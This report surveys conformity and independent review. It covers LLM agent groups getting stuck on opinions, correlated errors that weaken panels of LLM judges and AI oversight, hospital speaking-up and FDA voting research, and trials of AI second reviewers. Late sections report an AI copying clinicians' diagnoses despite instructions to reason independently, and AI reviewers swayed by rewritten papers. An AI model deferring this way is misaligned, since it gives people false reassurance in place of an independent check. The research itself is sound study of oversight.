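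If β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group would choose the opinion it leans towards 60 per cent of the time. If nine in ten of the others held the opposite opinion, it would choose the one it leans towards only 6 per cent of the time. The group would then keep the opinion its members lean against, even though each of them would probably have chosen the other one in an evenly divided group.

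For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group could get stuck like this. Temporary pressure could be enough to cause it. In one simulation, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they removed those agents. On other questions the group recovered. For example, Gemma agents always returned to preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels. In the paper, a group is misaligned when it settles against its own leaning, which may or may not be a mistake. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse a model's biases, and that the effect depends on group size in ways that are hard to predict.

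### Tests on models from late 2026

The most recent models still conform, at least in their choice of words. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested two versions each of GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini, including Gemini 4 Argon. Every model filled the gap in each of ten sentences 100 times. GPT-6 Luna, for example, most often wrote "relentless" in a sentence about the destruction of a rainforest. The researchers then told each model that other participants had all picked a word it had chosen less often, and asked it to choose between that word and the one it had chosen more often.

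When ten others picked a word that a model sometimes used itself, the model chose that word 49 percentage points more often than before. The average shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models also shifted by 30 points towards words they had never written but that meant nearly the same as their favourite, and didn't shift at all towards words with a very different meaning.

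Several words can fit the same sentence, so most of these shifts weren't errors. The resistance to distant words is encouraging, but many real mistakes are close to the truth. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps might move a model far, though they didn't test this.

Results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B almost never followed a unanimous wrong majority on a task like Asch's. This is the same model that gave way on 76 per cent of the humanities questions, where it faced written arguments. In contrast, gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the Asch experiment. It may have been reproducing a result it learned about in training, so a test that closely resembles a famous experiment could be a poor guide to how a model behaves when used for real work.

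### Errors that different models share

Different models can make the same mistakes even without seeing each other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public tests and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. If two models each picked a wrong answer at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Yet one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same developer tended to share errors, as did more accurate models. Goel and colleagues raised the resulting concern in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

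More recent studies have measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of LLM judges by estimating how many independent judges the panel is worth. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were still worth only about two. People often disagree about the language questions in that study, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

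Choosing the most accurate models doesn't always produce the best panel. The 32-model study improved one panel by replacing models ranked in the top six for accuracy with models ranked 15th or lower. This helped because the strongest models largely duplicated one another. In *SynthAVE* (2026), errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but together they still did better than any single judge.

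The same problem arises when one LLM checks another. If each is wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability p² + rp(1 − p). Suppose each misjudges 10 per cent of plans. Out of 1,000 plans, the first would misjudge 100, and an independent checker would miss ten of those errors. The checker would miss about 41 with a correlation of 0.34, and about 58 with 0.53. These correlations come from judging tasks and may differ in other work, but they suggest that a checker from another family is useful, though it will still miss many errors.

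A check that doesn't use an LLM may be more independent. In the clinic, a short program could multiply the number of nurses, the hourly rate and the hours. It wouldn't share an LLM's tendency to accept a plausible figure, but it would still return 2,016 if someone entered 28 hours instead of 14.

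## Field studies of speaking up and of how committees vote

Researchers running an experiment usually know the right answer and can count every mistake. Researchers studying a hospital often know only about the mistakes that staff report, so a team that hides its errors can look safer than one that reports them.

### Why good teams may report more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected drug errors in units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. Edmondson had expected the better-led units to have fewer errors. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while those in the punitive units tended to wear business suits.

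Edmondson concluded that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness may matter more. If one unit makes 20 drug errors a month and reports 80 per cent of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20 per cent, the first reports 16 and the second eight. The unit that makes fewer errors then appears to make twice as many. For the same reason, a rise in reports after a course on speaking up could mean that people are making more errors or that they are more willing to report them.

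The study shows why a hospital shouldn't reward wards for low error reports. It doesn't show that the better-led units made fewer errors, since nobody could count undetected errors, and eight units are a small sample. To find out whether care has become safer, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as deaths or an outside audit of patients' records.

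### Psychological safety and performance

In her later survey of 51 manufacturing teams, Edmondson avoided part of this problem by asking people who received each team's work to rate it. Teams that felt safer did more to learn from feedback and mistakes, and teams that did more of this got better ratings. A later meta-analysis of 136 samples, with more than 22,000 people, also found that psychological safety was associated with better performance at work. These are mostly correlations from surveys, and success may itself make a team feel safe.

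The questionnaires are also less well tested than their popularity suggests. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, examined 217 studies with data from about 504,000 people. People who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others, but the review found very little evidence on other basic points, such as whether a second survey would give the same result.

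Psychological safety has not yet been proven to benefit patients. The review *Psychological safety and patient safety* (2025) could not draw a clear conclusion about how the two are related, partly because reports of safety problems can be a sign of either high or low psychological safety, a problem Edmondson had found nearly thirty years earlier.

### How crews and surgical teams raise a concern

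Junior members who feel safe speaking up may still not know what to say, or what to do if nobody responds. Airlines developed crew resource management training after accidents in which crew members had noticed a problem but failed to get the captain to act. The training covers how crews divide tasks, share information and question decisions. It teaches captains to invite challenges and juniors to make them.

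One of its tools is the two-challenge rule. A pilot who sees a dangerous deviation points it out, and does so again if the pilot flying doesn't respond adequately. After two failed challenges, the pilot who spoke up assumes the other is incapacitated and takes the controls. The rule settles in advance how long to persist, which is hard to judge in the moment. It also gives the junior pilot a reason to act that doesn't require calling the captain incompetent.

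Hospitals have adopted a weaker version. A nurse can't take over an operation, so after two attempts to raise a concern, the nurse takes it to someone more senior. Many hospitals also teach a series of increasingly strong phrases, commonly "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". These phrases signal how serious a concern is and work better if the leader has learned to recognise them, but the speaker still has to explain what is wrong.

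### What training changes

Training in these methods can change what people report about themselves without changing their behavior. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review, found three studies in which more participants felt able to speak up after training, and two in which interns and residents spoke up more. But O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, found that results across healthcare were mixed and that few studies measured outcomes objectively. They concluded that education alone may not be enough to change long-standing habits.

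Simulated operations give a better measure of behaviour, because an actor can make a deliberate mistake while researchers watch who objects. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up or to a control group. In the simulation, participants had reason to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The workshop made no significant difference in any of the three cases. Participants said that uncertainty about the problem had held them back, and that a second opinion helped. A short course may do little to reduce that uncertainty or provide a second opinion, and experienced doctors may have firmer habits than the interns and residents in the earlier studies.

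Evidence on patients is rarer. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) compared 74 US Veterans Health Administration hospitals that had completed a training programme with 34 that had not. The programme drew on crew resource management and included a one-day course followed by a year of coaching. Surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the others. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after study, but the hospitals weren't randomly assigned. The programme also introduced briefings and checklists, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from people speaking up.

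### Surgical checklists

Hospitals have tried the checklist more widely than any other part of this approach. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items. The team goes through some before anaesthesia, some before the first incision and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are technical, such as confirming that the patient has had antibiotics. Others are social, such as having team members introduce themselves by name and role, and having the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each say what worries them about the operation.

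Two large studies reached different conclusions about whether surgical safety checklists save lives. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) followed patients in eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the checklist was introduced. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) did the same for 101 hospitals in the province.

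| | Eight hospitals worldwide | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths before / after | 1.5% / 0.8% | 0.71% / 0.65% |
| Complications before / after | 11.0% / 7.0% | 3.86% / 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller benefit. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. A 20 per cent fall would have prevented about 1.4 deaths per 1,000 operations, or roughly 150 over the three months after Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist.

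The patients and hospitals explain part of the difference. At the four of the eight hospitals that were in poorer countries, the death rate fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. At the four in richer countries, it fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been due to chance. A checklist helps less where teams already give antibiotics on time and monitor patients' oxygen levels.

Neither study had a control group. If surgery was becoming safer anyway, both would overstate the checklist's effect. The eight hospitals had also agreed to take part in a study, and their staff knew that researchers were collecting data, which may have made them more careful.

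A third possible explanation is how hospitals implemented the checklist. Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used it, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. But a hospital can report full compliance even if a nurse ticks the boxes while the surgeon scrubs. The eight hospitals had local teams working to introduce the checklist. Even there, staff carried out all six of the safety steps that researchers tracked for only 57 per cent of patients, up from 34 per cent before the checklist was introduced.

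In a randomised trial, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but that change wasn't statistically significant. A well-introduced checklist therefore probably prevents complications, but simply ordering its use may achieve little. Where it works, that may be because more patients get antibiotics rather than because anyone speaks more freely.

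### Voting in turn and voting together

Changing a voting rule is simpler than changing how a surgical team behaves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult decisions about drugs and medical devices. Until 2007, members generally voted aloud one after another, so an informational cascade could form. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, quote a doctor whom the chairman called on first in a 1999 vote on the painkiller Vioxx: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

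In August 2007 the committees switched to simultaneous voting, at first mostly by a show of hands and later with electronic buttons. The votes are still public, because members announce them after voting closes and can explain their choices.

Unanimous results then became less common. Newham and Midjord analysed 10,466 yes and no votes from 1996 to 2014, and found that 48 per cent of questions ended unanimously under sequential voting and 29 per cent under simultaneous voting. Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, report that unanimous results fell from 45 to 26 per cent across 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, or from 45 to 32 per cent after allowing for changes in the committees, products and questions. The two studies cover many of the same meetings, so neither independently confirms the other.

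### Were members following one another?

Unanimity may have fallen because the later drugs were harder to judge, so the fall doesn't prove that members had been copying earlier votes. Newham and Midjord consider the raw patterns consistent with herding but "not conclusive", so they built a statistical model. In the model, each committee member has a private impression of the drug, and some vote on that alone while others also consider earlier votes. The researchers use the simultaneous votes to help estimate how much members agree when they can't see each other's choices, and the order of the sequential votes to help estimate how much seeing earlier votes added to that agreement.

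By this estimate, about half of members took earlier votes into account, but only 9 per cent of sequential votes differed from the vote the member would otherwise have cast. That is about one vote in a committee of 11, which is enough to turn a ten-to-one result into a unanimous one. In one simulation, herding raised the share of unanimous results from 9 to 25 per cent. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55 compared with 38 per cent).

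As in a cascade, following earlier votes can be sensible for each member, but the FDA then learns less about what each expert thinks. In the model, committees reached the right assessment more often when they voted simultaneously, particularly when members had poor information. But the model leaves out the discussion before the vote. Under the old sequential system, later voters heard reasons along with votes, so good arguments may have persuaded some of the members whom the model counts as herding.

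One panel's votes don't fit a simple cascade well. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers non-unanimous votes on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. In meetings with sequential voting, members who voted later were more likely to be in the minority. If they had been copying the majority, they should have ended up in it. Members whose seats put them later in the speaking order were also more often in the minority, even in meetings with simultaneous voting. The study can't rule out cascades, because a complete one would end in a unanimous vote. But it suggests that speaking order, which the 2007 reform did not change, may matter too.

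Chan and Markou think the change had its main effect before anyone voted, because a member who expects to hear other people's votes and reasons has less need to question them during the discussion. After the change, the share of questions that members addressed to a colleague by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent, and speaking time became more equal. Discussions also covered a wider range of topics, judging by how widely the meanings of the words in the transcripts varied. This wider range statistically accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity.

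That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a wider vocabulary doesn't necessarily mean more relevant facts, and harder cases could both broaden a discussion and divide a committee. Still, other research on the committees also points to the value of discussion. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) estimates that deliberation significantly improves the accuracy of decisions, and *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity* (Saab) finds that good deliberation makes experts less likely to conform.

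### What counted as a yes

The reform also ended the practice of explaining a vote while casting it. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, studied 737 votes on 38 questions from the two and a half years before the change. Members often attached conditions to their answers. In 2005, a committee voted by 17 to 15 that Vioxx's benefits justified selling it again, but one of the 17 had said "Yes, but only for children" and another had wanted a lower dose. Without the four such votes that Urfalino and Costa count, the result would have been 13 in favour and 15 against. This was the only one of the 38 results that excluding conditional votes would have reversed. The FDA didn't bring the drug back.

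The transcripts also contain some direct evidence of influence. In 2003, a member said that in his reading everyone's answer should be no, but that "to go along with what I have heard here so far" he would vote yes, with conditions. Another member changed a no to a yes because colleagues had already voiced the reservation behind it. Counting votes alone would show both as moves towards the majority, though only the first looks like conformity. Urfalino and Costa suspect that most unanimous votes reflected real agreement, since the experts were seldom closely divided even when they disagreed.

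Once members could no longer qualify a yes, the abstention rate rose from 0.5 to 4 per cent. Chan and Markou count a vote with any abstention as not unanimous unless everyone abstains, so the extra abstentions could explain part of the fall in unanimity they found. The abstentions probably don't explain most of it, because Newham and Midjord found a similar fall using only yes and no votes.

Separating the vote from the explanation lets members share their reasons while keeping their conclusions independent. The clinic's team could have done this by discussing how each person had checked the figures and then voting on paper.

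### Did the committees give better advice?

Chan and Markou also looked at what later happened to drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious safety label.

| Later event | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
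| Existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees hadn't become more reluctant to recommend drugs, since they backed 67 per cent before the change and 72 per cent after it. But the newer drugs had been on the market for less time, so problems had less time to emerge. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. The estimate for strengthened warnings suggested an increase but was very uncertain.

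Even the fall in first warnings may have happened because more drugs already carried a boxed warning when they were approved. Chan and Markou's figures imply that the share rose from 39 per cent of the earlier drugs to 53 per cent of the later ones. Better discussions may have helped committees spot risks sooner, or the FDA may have become quicker to add warnings after the scandal over Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew in 2004. All the committees were supposed to change at once, which left no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest around the same time. Nobody can check whether the committees wrongly rejected good drugs, because those drugs rarely reach the market.

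Chan therefore goes too far in Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* by claiming that decisions made by simultaneous vote are "more than twice as effective". There is good evidence that simultaneous voting reduced unanimity, suggestive evidence that earlier votes had swayed some members, and weaker evidence that the advice improved. A committee doesn't need stronger evidence to adopt simultaneous voting, since the change takes almost no effort.

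### Permission to speak and a duty to answer

Goizueta's article introduces its case with aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 and the manufacturer had withdrawn by early 2024. A different voting rule wouldn't have prevented the approval. The advisory committee already used simultaneous voting, and its members were free to object. Almost all of them voted against the drug, but the FDA could overrule them and did.

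Psychological safety gives people permission to speak and protects those who object, but they can still stay silent, and a junior who is unsure may prefer to. A duty to speak removes that choice. The two-challenge rule requires a pilot to repeat a warning, and the surgical checklist requires each profession to state its concerns. People can still meet the duty with an empty phrase, and a leader can listen politely and carry on as before.

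A duty to answer objections falls on the leader. According to RAPS, a publisher of regulatory news, the FDA doesn't usually explain why it has approved a drug against a committee's advice. It did explain its approval of aducanumab, in a "response and rebuttal" that Daval and colleagues recommend as a model. Citeline's *Advisory Committees* reports that outside groups have asked the agency to routinely explain such decisions. Writing an explanation doesn't guarantee a better decision, and the FDA wrote one and still approved aducanumab. But writing one does require the decision-maker to address the objection itself. To answer the trainee in writing, the clinic's leader would have had to state how many hours she had counted.

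## Trials of AI as a second reviewer

A duty to answer objections only helps if someone finds the error. Organisations with too few people to check their work can use AI as a second reviewer, but the value of any second opinion depends on how independent it is.

### Four arrangements

Suppose two hospital staff normally check every plan for a vaccination clinic. The hospital could replace one of them with an AI. It could instead have an AI sort the plans by risk, so that both people check the risky ones and only one checks the rest. An AI could also comment on a finished review, such as by asking which numbers the reviewer meant by "the numbers look odd". Or a person and an AI could each check the plan without seeing the other's answer, then compare.

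Replacing a reviewer with an AI loses whatever that person would have noticed. Sorting plans by risk depends on an accurate risk score, because an error in a plan marked as safe gets less attention. An AI that only comments on a review can make it clearer without correcting a wrong conclusion. Having the AI and the human reviewer judge separately comes closest to independent review, but it saves no work, and someone still has to decide what to do when their answers differ.

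### Sorting mammograms by risk

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 106,000 women, randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers.

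*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a 2023 safety report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. A program gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at after reading the scan once without the marks. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 92 per cent had a score in the single-reader range.

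The reading counts below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the false-positive rates come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
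| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms. The evidence on cancers between screenings is weaker. There were 12 per cent fewer in the AI group, which ecancer presents as a reduction, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance that up to 20 per cent more would be acceptable, so the trial shows that the AI group did not do much worse on this measure, but not that it did better.

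Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have been found before the next screening, the two numbers should have been much closer. Chance may explain part of the gap, but some of the extra cancers were probably growing slowly. Finding those early could save lives later or lead to unnecessary treatment. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group. The worry about unnecessary treatment is greatest for low-grade in situ cancers, but Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade.

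The AI both sorted the scans and helped radiologists read them, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not test an AI working alone. But most scans lost their second reader, and this seems to have done little harm because the score predicted cancer well. In the safety report, 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group were among the 2,875 scans that scored 10. Only six were among the 30,464 that scored 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000 scans.

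Neither group had independent review, because the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict, as is normal in that part of Sweden. The AI group's radiologists also saw the risk score, which could lead to anchoring, where the first figure or verdict someone sees pulls their judgement towards it. Lång and colleagues intended the score to influence radiologists. They expected it to reduce false alarms on low-risk scans and missed cancers on high-risk ones. This makes sense as long as the score is reliable, but they warn that radiologists could come to rely on it too much.

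Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested replacing radiologists with AI. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist and an AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The radiologists couldn't see the AI's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so it couldn't anchor their judgments. A scan with a high enough AI score was discussed at a meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The review advises against averaging this study with the trial of sorting, because they addressed different questions.

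### Detection after the AI is switched off

An AI that improves results while people use it might leave them worse at working without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists colonoscopy and breast screening among the tasks with the strongest evidence that AI helps. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen.

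Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent after the centres had begun using it routinely.

The doctors may have become less practised at searching, or less attentive when they expected no help. But the study was observational, so it doesn't establish that the AI caused the fall. Other things may have changed at the centres between the two periods, such as how busy the doctors were or whether they kept the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas. Still, a fall of this size is a good reason to monitor unaided performance.

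The mammography trial offers some indirect evidence on whether using AI weakens radiologists' unaided reading. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so the same 16 people worked both with and without AI. If using AI had made them worse at reading alone, they would have found fewer cancers in the comparison group, and the trial would have exaggerated the AI's benefit. There was no obvious sign of this. Without AI, they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers had planned the trial around a rate of 5 in the existing programme. But these radiologists kept practising without AI throughout the trial. A hospital that used AI for every scan would end that practice and lose its best means of noticing a decline in skill.

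### Feedback on reviews already written

Research conferences also have trouble finding enough reviewers. Before accepting a paper, a conference asks several researchers to assess it, a process called peer review. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested AI feedback on reviews at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They randomly selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 of these received it.

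About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 posted comments visible only to the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs. It looked for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. When one reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", the system pointed to the paper's Llama 2 results, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

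Reviewers revised 26.6 per cent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 per cent in the comparison group. The first figure excludes reviews that the researchers selected for feedback but that received none, mostly because the AI found nothing to improve. Even if nobody revised any of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4 per cent, so the feedback clearly led people to make changes. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 per cent of them. However, these pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

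The conference accepted 32.3 per cent of papers that had at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 per cent of papers that had none, a difference that was not statistically significant. The feedback may still have changed which papers the conference accepted, and nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. There was little reason to expect a large change, because the AI never saw the reviewers' scores and the researchers had designed it to improve existing criticisms rather than add new ones. It also rarely reported that a reviewer had misunderstood something, because it had to quote a passage that proved the mistake.

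The feedback therefore did more to clarify objections than to correct them. Clearer objections may be harder to dismiss. Authors' replies were 6 per cent longer when the review had been assigned to receive AI feedback, and reviewers' responses to those replies were 5.5 per cent longer. Reviewers also formed their own view before seeing the feedback, so the AI could not anchor their initial judgement of the paper.

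### AI reviews at conferences in 2026

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) went further for its 2026 conference and had an AI write its own reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in the full review received one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. It examined each paper in five stages, running code to test calculations and searching the web for earlier work, and then criticised and revised its own draft. The whole process took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

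Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. They rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest lead was 0.67 points on a five-point scale, for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews gave more weight to minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47 per cent said the AI raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent said it missed points a person would probably have caught.

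Only 14 per cent of committee members said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Since every paper got an AI review, there was no comparison group to show whether decisions improved. The survey was also voluntary, and authors, who were judging reviews of their own work, favoured the AI more than committee members did.

Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on published papers into which an LLM had inserted 783 errors. The system reported 64 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent for an LLM given a single instruction to review the paper. The system did best on errors of correctness (76 per cent) and worst on claims about a paper's significance (45 per cent). The stage that focused on significance had caught 53 per cent of those, so the final review left out some errors the system had already found. An LLM also judged whether each review had caught the error,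 and the test did not count false alarms. Errors that an LLM invents may be easier for another LLM to find than the ones scientists make.

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested whether reviewers should be allowed to consult an LLM while forming their own judgement. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) compared a policy that banned LLMs with one that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper's quality. From the papers whose authors accepted either policy, the researchers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the looser policy.

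The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 per cent of those under the looser rule. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7 per cent longer, and the senior researchers who oversaw the reviews rated them very slightly higher, it seems partly because of their length.

Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of those under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5 per cent of those under the looser rule admitted a use that it prohibited. These figures may be too low, because the survey was voluntary and excluded people whom the conference had already caught. The policies still affected behaviour, since an AI-writing detector classed as human-written 48 per cent of reviews by people randomly assigned the ban and 35 per cent of reviews by those assigned the looser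 rule. The choice between these policies hardly affected decisions, but the experiment can't show what would have happened if everyone had obeyed them, or if reviewers had openly let an LLM judge the papers.

An earlier observational study, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson's *The AI Review Lottery* (2025), linked AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 to higher scores and more acceptances. The two results are compatible because that study examined reviews that showed signs of AI use, while the ICML experiment tested the effect of a rule. Reviewers who choose to use AI may also already be more generous.

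Conferences ask several people to review a paper because they notice different things. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that AI reviews would reduce this variety. They had AI reviewers assess 60 papers from ICLR 2026 and measured how similar the reviews of each paper were in meaning and wording. The average similarity was 0.88 for AI reviews and 0.81 for human ones, where 1 means identical. Some of the similarity came from stock questions. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22 per cent of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1 per cent.

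The AI reviewers were also easy to influence. Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM a paper and its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper without adding new research. The rewrite raised AI scores by 0.45 points. Similarly, the way the clinic leader presented her draft affected the answer she got when she asked for a check, although the figures stayed the same.

Baumann and colleagues also report that human scores predicted acceptance at ICLR better than AI scores did. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82 per cent of the time and the higher average AI score about 71 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that people judged the papers better, because their scores helped determine which papers the conference accepted. Most papers also had more human reviews than AI reviews, and an average of several scores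 is usually more reliable than a single score.

A more direct test is under way at NeurIPS, another large AI conference. In its 2026 experiment, reviewers work without help, with an LLM they can use freely, or with an LLM and more guidance. The senior researchers who rate the reviews will not know which group each review came from. AI can also help before peer review starts. In January 2026, ICML gave authors private AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before the submission deadline. Authors could use it to fix errors, and it could not influence reviewers' verdicts because reviewers never saw it.

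### Who should judge first

When a person and an AI both assess a case, either can anchor the other. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through diagnostic cases with an AI. The AI gave its opinion first in one version, and the clinician did in the other. The AI then summarized and commented on where the two agreed and disagreed, and the clinician made the final decision.

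*From Tool to Teammate*, a preprint by Everett and colleagues, reports that clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI went first, 82 per cent when it went second, and 75 per cent when they used conventional resources. Both AI versions were significantly better than conventional resources, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The comparison with conventional resources also doesn't separate the effect of the summary of disagreements from the effect of simply having an AI's opinion.

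The order had a clearer effect on the AI. The researchers had instructed it to reason independently, but its answers often followed the clinician's when it went second. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's 48 per cent of the time when the AI went second and 3 per cent when it went first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 per cent. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the trial, and the sample is small, but the difference in diagnoses is large.

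A clinician who got the same three diagnoses back might have felt reassured, even though the AI was partly repeating what it had just read. Clinicians seem to have been less inclined to copy the AI's whole list, but they may still have been anchored more subtly, for example by dropping a correct diagnosis that the AI left out.

Telling an AI to ignore an opinion is therefore a poor safeguard, but withholding the opinion is easy. Software can send the AI the case notes without the clinician's answer, and hide the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded their own. Neither can then anchor the other's first judgement. They can still share errors for other reasons, such as notes that leave out an important symptom.

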